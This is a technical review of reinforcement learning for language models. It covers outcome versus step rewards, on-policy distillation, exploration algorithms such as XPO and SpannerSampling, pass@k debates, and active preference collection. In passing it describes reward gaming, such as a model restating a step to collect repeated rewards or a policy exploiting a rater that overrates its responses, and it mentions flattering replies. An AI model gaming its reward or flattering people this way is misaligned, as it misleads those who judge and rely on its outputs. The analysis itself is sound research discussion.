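In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved that a learner that chooses its own responses and sees only their total rewards needs on the order of C · H³/ε² responses, apart from a factor for the complexity of the function classes. The total reward lies between 0 and 1, and C is the coverability, the lowest coverage coefficient that a single data distribution could achieve for all candidate policies. According to Chen and colleagues, this is about H times as many responses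 as the learner would need with step rewards, and the same rate holds when it learns from comparisons.

The algorithm estimates the step rewards and the value of future steps together. Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail, because the learner may keep collecting responses that don't reveal the model's error.

Chen and colleagues also constructed two-step tasks without good coverability, in which the reward depends on d features. About d²/ε² attempts are enough when the learner sees the reward for each step, but the number needed grows exponentially with d when it sees only the total. Learning from the total is as hard as finding a hidden direction when nearly all choices give the same result and only those close to that direction give a better one.

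The favourable theorems therefore depend on coverage of single steps and on a total reward that is the sum of the rewards for each step. These two conditions conflict in a language model. If the state is the complete text so far, an all-or-nothing reward is technically a sum in which every step except the last has a reward of zero. But two different beginnings then never lead to the same state, so covering the last step means covering the complete response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for the token-by-token version of DPO.

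One could instead treat two texts as the same state if they establish the same facts, such as a distance of 120 km. This restores coverage of single steps, but the state must then also record whether an earlier mistake has spoiled the answer, which outcome supervision doesn't reveal.

Neither problem arises if the reward depends only on a few features of the complete response, such as its tone. Outcome supervision should therefore be a much greater disadvantage for training long chains of reasoning than for training the style of a chat reply.

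### Step scores without step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) showed, as Emadi recounts, that labels on individual steps substantially improve mathematical reasoning. Human annotators had to provide these labels, and later methods have tried to avoid that expense by learning from outcomes alone, as DeepSeek R1 did, or by calculating step scores from outcomes.

To score a step, the algorithm has a model continue the response several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then subtracts the first success rate from the second. In the train example, if 65% of continuations succeed after step 1 and only 5% succeed after step 2, step 2 has an advantage of −0.60.

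Jia and colleagues proved that these advantages can replace the true step rewards without changing which policy is best. For text, this is because each advantage is a change in the success rate, so the advantages of all steps add up to the final result minus the success rate at the start. That starting rate is the same for every response to the prompt.

The success rates themselves don't have this property. A model rewarded with the success rate after every step could collect 0.65 repeatedly by restating step 1. Jia and colleagues also prove that such rewards can lead to a worse policy.

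Scoring steps by sampling continuations replaces human labour with computation. Using 16 continuations for each of five steps requires 80 additional partial responses. Even then, at a success rate of 65%, each estimate has a standard error of 0.12. The estimates also give little information when the model almost never succeeds.

### A teacher that scores every token

A stronger model can score each token without completing the response. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes a method in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for token yₜ is

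log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student gives "210" in step 2 a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the reward is −6.4. In step 3, the teacher, given the student's 210, also assigns 330 a high probability, so the reward is close to zero. The penalty therefore falls on the mistake and not on the correct steps that follow from it. In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, the wrong final answer receives no penalty because it follows from what the student had already written.

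Averaged over the student's responses, these rewards sum to the negative KL divergence between student and teacher. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also minimises a divergence, in this case from the policy π* that maximises the penalised reward, but it has to find π* from scores. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities are available from the start.

The method comes in versions that resemble the feedback regimes of online learning. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, distinguish three:

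- The sampled-token version uses the teacher's probability only for the token that the student wrote, much like bandit feedback. Thinking Machines Lab used this version.
- The top-k version compares the two models on the k tokens that the student considers most likely.
- The full-vocabulary version compares them on every possible next token, which is full information about the teacher at that position.

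Even the last version gives no information about positions the student never reaches. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and 100 positions, the student receives five million probabilities, but all of them concern continuations of one response. They also describe what the teacher would write, which may differ from what people prefer.

### How large the saving is

*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post, reports that Thinking Machines Lab found a 50- to 100-fold efficiency gain over reinforcement learning. Other comparisons in the lab's article show smaller gains.

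| Comparison | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, existing teacher solutions | Supervised training on about 2 million prompts | 9 times less computation |
| Thinking Machines Lab, new teacher solutions | The same, plus the cost of generating the solutions | about 30 times less computation |
| Qwen3 team | Reinforcement learning | 10 times fewer GPU hours |

The first two rows concern an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated the supervised baseline to 70% from its earlier trend rather than training that far. In the Qwen3 comparison, distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

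The calculations in the table leave out the resources needed to train the teacher. They compare what it takes to copy a skill with what it takes to discover it or copy it another way. If no suitable teacher exists, someone has to train one first, perhaps with reinforcement learning. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends first using sparse rewards to train a strong model that can discover better behaviour, then using token-level scores to pass that behaviour on to a smaller model.

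### What a teacher has to provide

The basic distillation recipe assumes a competent teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that a student needs other training first if it can't yet produce responses in a usable format. Once it can, distillation has an advantage over reinforcement learning on very hard tasks, because the student receives useful scores even if it never succeeds.

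A better test score doesn't guarantee a better teacher. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter student model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost all its gains. It fell to about the same level with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had scored slightly higher than it. Both teachers came from the same model family and apparently reasoned in similar ways, which the student copied along with their weaknesses.

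When Li and colleagues instead used teachers trained further with reinforcement learning, students improved much more. They conclude that the teacher must have learned something the student hasn't, and that the two must reason in compatible ways. In successful runs, the overlap between the two models' lists of most likely next tokens rose from 72% to 91%.

The teacher's scores also become less reliable as the response gets longer. Li and colleagues found that instability began at late tokens and spread to earlier ones. *On Policy Distillation* reports that Fu, Huang and colleagues found the sampled-token version brittle on long tasks. Dense feedback therefore doesn't solve this problem, because a teacher may judge poorly after a long beginning that it would never have written.

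More scores per response can even make training worse. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) compared training on all tokens with training on a random subset, using the same number of updates. A 0.6-billion-parameter student reached 38.4% accuracy with 80% of the tokens and 30.2% with all of them. For a 4-billion-parameter student, a random 10% was almost as good as all tokens (70.6% against 71.2%), and 30% was slightly better (72.6%). Much of the token-level feedback seems redundant, at least in this setting, so counting scores overstates how much the student learns.

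### Critiques in words

A written critique can provide some of the same detail without a stronger model. For example, "Step 2 is wrong, because 80 × 3 is 240" identifies the mistake and corrects it. Even a critique that named only the first wrong step would reduce the search in the 20-step example from about 524,000 attempts to 11.

A choice between two responses doesn't show why the rater preferred one, but a written critique can. A rater who writes "this answer flatters me" identifies both the feature that decided the comparison and the direction of its effect. The comment doesn't show how much weight flattery carries, which would still take hundreds of comparisons to estimate precisely.

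To train on a critique, the algorithm has to translate it into changes in probability, and on-policy distillation is one way to do this. Li and colleagues mention work from 2026 in which a model acts as its own teacher after receiving privileged information, and a critique could serve as that information. One copy of the model would receive the critique and score the original response. If that copy gives "210" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.6, the reward for that token is −4.1, while tokens the critique doesn't affect receive rewards near zero.

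This only works if the model understands the critique and can apply it at the right place. The student would learn from a mistaken critique just as easily, since distillation moves it towards its teacher whether or not the teacher is right. The source of the critique also matters, as it does with rewards, because a critique that the model writes without a person's comment or a program's error message can only draw on what the model already knows.

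## Can training find good responses that the model rarely produces?

Critiques and teachers' scores concern text that the model has already written, so they are of little help if the model almost never writes a good response. Suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the model produces the good one once in a million attempts. With full information, Hedge would receive the good response's reward in the first round, but with bandit feedback the model first has to produce that response, which takes a million attempts on average.

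In theory, an algorithm that submits only informative responses for judging can learn from a modest number of rewards, but it still has to generate a very large number of responses. Experiments with automatic checkers are mostly consistent with this. Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers that it already gave occasionally, although some work from 2026 also reports that models learned to solve problems they couldn't solve before training.

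### Counting judgements and samples separately

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count reward queries, which ask a person or a checker to judge a response, and sampling calls, which ask a model to generate one. The goal is to find a policy within ε of the best under a KL penalty. They assume that differences in reward are weighted sums of d features, which describes a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

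The simplest online method, online DPO, samples two responses from the current policy, obtains their rewards and refits the policy. It explores passively, since it tries only what the policy happens to produce, and it pays for a judgement of every sample. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound by Xie and colleagues (2024) for this method. The number of reward queries is at least of order

min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

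where C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy and R_max the largest possible reward difference. C is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the reference model before a good one turns up by chance. For the response with a probability of one in a million, it depends on the penalty as follows.

| β | Probability under the best policy | C | exp(R_max/β) | Penalised value gained over the reference model |
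|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 21,600 | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 998,000 | 485 million | 0.31 |

Under a strong penalty, even the best policy rarely gives the good response, so failing to find it makes almost no difference. When the penalty is weak, finding it becomes worthwhile but takes many samples.

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), explores actively. In each round, it obtains a judgement comparing a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. It then refits the policy as DPO does, but with a bonus for giving less probability to the reference model's responses. By the formula for the best policy, this is equivalent to favouring reward functions under which the best policy would gain the most over the reference model. If flattery weights of −0.8 and +0.8 fit the data equally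 well, a pessimistic learner avoids flattering responses, whereas XPO favours +0.8, tries a flattering response and learns from the judgement.

XPO needs about d²/ε² reward queries, however rarely the reference model gives a good response. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000, ignoring constants. (With comparisons instead of scores, the bound also has a factor of exp(R_max).) But the bonus makes the training objective non-convex, and nobody has shown how to minimise it in a reasonable time, even for this simple class of policies.

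### The hidden response

Foster and colleagues proved that exploration cannot reduce the number of sampling calls in the same way. Their proof needs only one prompt. The reference model nearly always gives a useless response and occasionally a hidden one with a reward of 1. The features of the hidden response form a vector that points in a direction unknown to the learner, while the features of every other response are all zero. The learner may sample from the reference model or from any policy of the form

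π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ / β)

where φ(y) stands for the features and the learner chooses the weights θ, with length at most 1. The right θ would make the hidden response common.

Suppose β = 0.05, d = 8,000 and the reference model gives the hidden response once in 22,000 attempts. Guessing θ is unlikely to help much, because two random directions in 8,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular. A typical guess changes the probability of the hidden response by only about 25%, and the chance that a guess multiplies it by 2.7 or more is at most about 1 in 22,000. Finding the response by sampling from the reference model also takes about 22,000 attempts. The remaining option is to submit arbitrary texts to the judge without sampling them, which takes a number of reward queries proportional to the number of possible responses.

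In general, a learner that makes fewer reward queries than an eighth of the number of possible responses needs sampling calls of order

min{C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2)}

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Judgements are not the bottleneck here. Useless responses have no features, so the learner can discard them unjudged and ask for a reward only when something different appears. A learner that could inspect the features of every possible response would find the hidden one immediately, but with 10^470 candidates that is out of the question.

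### SpannerSampling

An algorithm by Foster and colleagues, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of judgements small and generates only as many responses as the lower bound requires, up to polynomial factors. It works as follows:

1. The reference model generates many pairs of responses. The algorithm checks whether the pairs judged so far already determine the difference in reward closely enough. If they do, it discards the new pair, and otherwise it asks for both rewards.
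2. It fits the weights of the features to all rewards collected so far.
3. It draws more responses from the reference model and accepts each with a probability that grows with its estimated reward. If the judged pairs from step 1 leave a reward difference too uncertain, the algorithm treats the estimated difference as zero.
4. It obtains the rewards of an accepted response and an ordinary one from the reference model, then returns to step 2.

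Step 1 resembles the interface of Wang and colleagues, which asks raters only when the remaining reward functions disagree. After comparisons of B, C and D, the algorithm would ask about a flattering response but not about one that is only correct and clear. Generating more responses therefore doesn't increase the number of judged pairs, which depends on the number of features.

SpannerSampling makes of order R_max² · d² / (β · min{ε, β}) reward queries, with no factor of C. The number of sampling calls is of order C · (R_max²/β²) times the square of the number of reward queries, so its dependence on C matches the lower bound. With d = 10, R_max = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are about 100,000 reward queries and C times 10^12 sampling calls, so the guarantee is far from practical. The finished policy also needs up to about C samples from the reference model per answer, so the search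 continues after training.

A better training objective cannot replace this extra sampling. Foster and colleagues consider algorithms that sample all their trial responses from policies of the form above, as online DPO and XPO do. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no such algorithm can both learn from few rewards and run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow with exp(1/β). The proof shows that finding a policy that produces informative responses is as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies close to the maximum possible number of clauses in a logical formula.

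Exploring one token at a time can require far fewer sampling calls, because the coverage coefficient for single tokens can be exponentially smaller than the one for complete responses. Another algorithm in the paper returns to selected partial responses and samples continuations from there. It needs a number of sampling calls polynomial in the token-level coefficient, although it still receives rewards only for complete responses. The algorithm assumes that the best policy's next-token probabilities follow from known features of the text so far, which isn't guaranteed even when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept.

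### The base model barrier

XPO and SpannerSampling need few rewards because every judgement provides information about the weights of features that other responses share. A checker that accepts only one exact response provides much less information. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study this case in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens, with k options for each token. If all earlier tokens are correct, a weighted sum of known features scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other option.

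If the base model, from which reinforcement learning starts, gives the correct response with probability α, a version of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries. This is feasible when α is 1%. It is hopeless when α is close to k^(−N), the success rate of random guessing.

The average error over all prompts depends on the likelihood quantile Q(ε), Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's term for the success rate that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of the prompts. Suppose the base model succeeds less than once in a million attempts on 5% of prompts and at least once in 100 attempts on the rest. An error of 10% then takes about 100/γ² reward queries, but an error of 1% can take a million/γ² or more. In the worst case, every algorithm needs at least about 1/(Q(ε) · γ²) queries. If Q(ε) is no higher than the success rate of random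 guessing, the number of queries grows exponentially with response length.

Better pretraining doesn't remove this barrier in the worst case. To raise Q(ε) above the level of random guessing, any pretraining method needs about 1/(γ²ε) correct examples. With slightly more than that, ordinary supervised training already achieves an error of about ε, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

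The bound counts queries to both a learned reward model and the true reward. Jia and colleagues showed that a learner can efficiently fit step rewards to outcome labels under their assumptions, but finding a high-scoring response can still take exponentially many attempts. If a reward after each token shows whether the response is right so far, the worst-case factor falls from k^N to N · k.

A synthetic experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu shows the barrier in a small model. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and each response was 128 tokens long. On four clusters, the base model had a probability below 10⁻¹² of giving the correct response. Training used 4,000 batches of 1,024 samples, or about 128,000 attempts per cluster. At the initial probability, the chance of even one success in a given one of these four clusters is below one in seven million. With rewards for complete responses,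 the success rate on the four clusters stayed near zero, while rewards for each token raised it.

They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 competition mathematics problems. Both had an estimated quantile of zero on the hardest problems, which they take as a sign that training had not enabled the model to solve problems that the base model couldn't. But they sampled only 64 answers per problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a more than 50% chance of giving no correct answer in 64 attempts, so a zero doesn't mean that the base model couldn't solve the problem.

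### Choosing informative comparisons

With human raters, an exploration bonus can also lead to the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan (2025) show this for several algorithms that use one in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. One of them, VPO, compares two responses from its current policy and favours reward functions under which the best policy would outperform a fixed baseline policy by the most.

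Suppose there are three responses. The first is worth 1, the other two are worth 0, and the baseline policy usually gives the first. If the first comparison involves only the other two (probability 4/9), it provides no information about the good response. The bonus then lowers VPO's estimate of the good response's value, because a low estimate makes the other two appear to gain the most over the baseline. VPO keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other and never tests this estimate. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, Li and Yan prove that VPO has at least a 16% chance of staying half a point below the best policy for about 11,000 rounds.

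XPO and a similar algorithm, SELM, avoid this by comparing each new response with one from the reference model. But if the reference response is much worse, the new response wins almost every comparison, the same problem Chen and colleagues found with weak opponents.

The remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to measure the bonus against the most recent policy instead of a fixed one. The opponent then improves with the learner, and the comparisons concern the differences that matter for the next improvement. Regret is of order

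κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))

apart from factors polynomial in the number of responses, R_max and log T. Here κ limits how much less often the reference model may give a clearly preferred response than a worse one. If it gives the better response a million times less often and β = 0.1, κ^β is only about 4. For T = 100,000, the other factor is about 420 with β = 0.1 and 2,200 with β = 1.

Regret therefore grows faster with T than the √T rate in earlier analyses of VPO, XPO and SELM, and much faster than the logarithmic regret that other algorithms achieve under a KL penalty. But the √T bounds contain constants that are exponential in R_max/β, and Li and Yan conjecture that removing these constants must make regret grow faster with T. The later bound by Wu, Shi and colleagues, which is logarithmic in T and grows only in proportion to 1/β, seems to be evidence against this conjecture, at least when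 rewards lie between 0 and 1. The new scheme's guarantee also covers only a single prompt with a limited number of unrelated responses, so it doesn't directly apply to language models.

The evidence that deliberate exploration helps language models on ordinary prompts is weak. The exploration algorithm of Chen and colleagues improved on iterative DPO's win rate by less than one percentage point, and greedy sampling did about as well as methods with an exploration bonus in the simulations by Wu, Yang and colleagues. Models probably give good answers to everyday requests often enough that training with a bonus uncovers little more. Hard mathematics problems are a better test because correct answers can be very rare.

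### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

The usual measure for such problems is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models from several families with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models could solve more problems when given many attempts. They concluded that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models.

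| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem 2 | 2% | 0.05% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 56% |

After training, the model is almost three times as good on the first attempt but has nearly lost the ability to solve problem 2. *Reasoning with Sampling* by Karan and Du (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning mainly "sharpens" the base model by concentrating probability on its best answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report that sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution can match or beat reinforcement learning.

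*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to prompts at the edge of the base model's ability, where correct answers are rare and training can commit to a wrong approach before sampling one. On easy prompts, correct answers are too common to disappear, and on impossible prompts there are none to lose. Preventing the loss would preserve abilities the base model already had, but would not by itself add new ones.

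*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. It tracks individual problems through training and finds that the model becomes able to solve some that it initially failed in all 256 attempts. The model also loses the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training continues. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model has become able to solve new ones.

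A second experiment in the same paper varied which problems the model learned from. Updating only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks. Updating on problems with higher success rates could lower pass@256, and the drop grew as the success rate rose. Basic GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, so the gain presumably depends on a different advantage calculation or on successes in later attempts.

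Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, over 13 checkpoints on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems. They also trained small classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activations, and the classifiers did not become more accurate as the model trained.

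The classifiers' results fit this interpretation, but the rise in pass@256 is weaker evidence for it. The share of problems left unsolved fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, which could reflect either new solutions or ones the model could already produce, but too rarely to appear in 256 attempts. Some successes may also be lucky guesses. A model that guesses the right number 1% of the time has a 92% chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts, even if its reasoning is wrong.

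Newly solvable problems are consistent with the lower bounds. A model with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, but a 95% chance of finding at least one correct answer in 3,000 attempts during training. Training on easier problems can also make a rare answer more common. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it succeeds about six times in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems teaches it to get each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. The hidden-response proof excludes this kind of help because it uses only one prompt, and the base model barrier describes the worst case, in which learning on some prompts doesn't help enough with the others.

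When a model's own attempts are not enough, a teacher can supply the missing responses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first uses repeated sampling to find problems near or beyond the limit of a model's ability. It then gives the model teacher guidance on those problems and uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The guidance makes correct answers likely enough to sample that reinforcement learning no longer depends on chance to find them.

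## How much does collecting feedback during training save in practice?

In a simulation at Google DeepMind, a model that received feedback throughout training needed less than a tenth as many comparisons as one trained on a fixed dataset. Other experiments found smaller savings, and one found no consistent benefit from choosing which responses to compare. In most of these experiments, a reward model or a language model stood in for the human raters.

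Live users can provide far more feedback than paid labelers, but they judge only the response they see, and bad responses affect them directly. In one experiment on choosing among six language models, regret was 5 to 21 times as high with bandit feedback as with full information for the same number of feedback requests.

### The DeepMind experiment

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning and used 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, science and other topics. For each prompt, the algorithm submitted two responses to a simulated rater, which chose between them. The rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human judgements. It scored both responses and drew the winner at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its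 choices were noisy.

The team compared four algorithms:

- Offline training collects all comparisons on responses from the initial model, then fits a reward model and optimises the policy against it.
- Periodic training stops after every 25,600 comparisons, retrains both models from their starting points on all the data so far, and collects the next comparisons with the new policy.
- Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
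- Information-directed exploration also updates after every 64 comparisons, but it chooses which responses to compare.

The last algorithm samples 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 pairs. It adds 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model, and each head predicts a reward for every response. The heads start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons, so their disagreement indicates uncertainty, as in an ensemble of reward models. The algorithm requests feedback on the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the heads.

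This differs from choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome. If all heads give the first response a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and the rater's choice would contradict none of them. If half of them predict 10% and half 90%, the variance is 0.16, and either choice would be evidence against half of them. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

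Online training often improves a model for a while and then makes it much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the policy update for each response. The update normally raises or lowers a response's probability in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is its predicted chance of beating its opponent. If p is 0.7, the response gets +0.2 and its opponent gets −0.2. With a constant of 0.05, for example, these would become +0.25 and −0.15. One plausible reason this helps is that pushing some sampled responses down as hard as others are pushed up can move probability to texts that no rater has judged.

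The team measured the win rate on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's response to the initial model's. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration had reported gains of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

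### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that exploration with a million comparisons would match offline training with a billion. To get this number, they fitted a curve to the win rates of each method,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. The offline curve would have to remain accurate for 5,000 times as many comparisons as in the largest run.

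Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain is proportional to n^(b₂/b₁ − 1), where n is the number of comparisons, b₁ is the exponent for offline training and b₂ is the exponent for exploration. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, b₂ has to be about 2.2 times b₁. If b₂ were only 1.5 times b₁, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 70.

The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. If offline training levelled off earlier, it might never catch up, however many comparisons it had. If exploration levelled off first, the gain would be smaller than projected.

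### What the tenfold saving includes

The experiments behind the tenfold gain compare methods that differ in more than the timing of feedback. The offline algorithm updates its policy on random pairs, without the added constant. The online algorithms also use pairs made up of the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among 16 samples. After each batch, they train on another 64 prompts that the rater never sees. They therefore generate about 32 responses per comparison, while offline training generates about four. Some of the saving in human labels may come from this extra computation or from better policy updates.

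The team developed all four algorithms itself, by trial and error, and deliberately left out details needed to reproduce them. A stronger offline baseline might narrow the gap.

Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues that had already found an advantage for online training, and they attribute this advantage to coverage. A fixed dataset contains only responses like the initial model's, while fresh comparisons use responses from the policy as it improves. But fresh responses can help even without fresh human judgements, as they did in experiments by Swamy and colleagues.

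A larger uncertainty is that the simulated rater both supplies the training labels and judges the result. If the policy finds responses that this rater overrates, its win rate rises even if the responses are no better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure with DeBERTa, a much weaker reward model. Win rates often exceeded 90%, while accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten percentage points. A rater based on Gemini should be harder to exploit, but only human judges could show how much of the gain carries over. The simulated rater also follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the learning algorithm assumes, and people may not.

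Figures from another project give an idea of what a tenfold saving is worth. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those rates, 200,000 comparisons would cost $20,000 to $140,000 and take 67 to 100 weeks, while 20,000 would cost $2,000 to $14,000 and take 7 to 10 weeks. For a team of this size, the time saved may matter more than the money.

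Collecting labels online also makes people and computers wait for each other. At 2,500 comparisons a week, a batch of 64 takes more than four hours. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) note in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* that this makes active learning with human raters expensive, and that developers use reward models instead of the raters.

### Which comparisons are worth asking for

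More comparisons do not always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial data, but the reward model hardly improved. Several methods therefore try to spend a limited budget on the most useful pairs.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) use an algorithm that asks a rater only if the estimated reward difference between two responses is too uncertain. When rewards are weighted sums of d features, the number of queries is at most of order d²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest reward gap between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 10,000 for d = 10 and Δ = 0.1. But language models often produce near-ties, and with Δ = 0.001 the limit rises to 100 million.

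The practical version builds on DPO. When the model is confident about a pair, it trains on its own prediction of the winner instead of a rater's label. On a dataset of 62,000 comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model needed about half the labels and scored 0.35% higher than ordinary DPO on a set of benchmarks, so the two methods performed about equally well. However, a confident but wrong prediction can become a training label that no rater corrects.

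*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends asking about pairs with a small predicted reward difference and using more of the budget in early rounds. This fits the theory, in which close comparisons are the most informative. The evidence again comes from a simulated rater, and the cost calculation treats all pairs as equally hard to judge, although people may need more time for close pairs.

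Oh and colleagues found that actively selecting response pairs had no consistent advantage in win rates over choosing them at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They used online DPO to train models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The active method first picks prompts to which the model gives highly varied responses, then picks the response pairs with the largest reward difference by the model's own estimate. The tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with judges ranging from DeBERTa to GPT-5.

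Active selection prevented a large drop in accuracy for Gemma-2B. When the model learned harmlessness from a safety reward model, training on random pairs lowered its average accuracy on standard tests by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. With actively selected pairs, its accuracy stayed almost unchanged. Stronger models benefited much less from active selection.

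Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs are good enough because responses from the current policy are already so informative. This can't fully explain the different results, because Asghari and colleagues also sampled from the current policy. The selection rule is a more likely reason. Disagreement among 100 heads shows that a prediction is uncertain, but a large predicted difference doesn't. Oh and colleagues also trained without a separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues could not make any such method competitive with their online algorithm.

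### Judging two, four or thirty responses

Full information would mean judging every possible response, but experiments can only approach this by judging more of the available ones. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models answer about 60,000 prompts. A language model scored responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Each selection method then selected one pair of responses per prompt for its own dataset.

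The team used each dataset to fine-tune the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks, and the last column comes from RewardBench 2, a test for reward models.

| Pair in the dataset | Responses judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
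|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four and a random one of the other three | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst under random reward estimates (DRTS) | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Widest uncertainty range for the win probability (InfoMax) | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
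| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Large and small Qwen model | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues regard differences below 0.8 points for fine-tuning and 2 points for reward models as noise. By this standard, judging four responses instead of two didn't help. Judging all 30 raised the fine-tuned model's average by 6.5 points compared with random pairs. The gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, and AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well people would like the responses. Accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, and the model followed instructions less well.

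The two methods that selected for large gaps did at least as well as judging all 30 responses, with only two judgements per prompt. They used a reward model trained on earlier comparisons to predict which responses would be good and bad. In this experiment, the model's predicted scores were therefore an adequate substitute for judging every response.

But the experiment used the fuller information only to choose a pair. Thirty scores give 435 pairwise comparisons, and the dataset kept one. A method that trained on all the scores might gain more.

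The saving also depends on what the data is used for. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset, a saving of only about a third. Because 30 models had to answer every prompt, collecting data this way takes fewer judgements but more computation.

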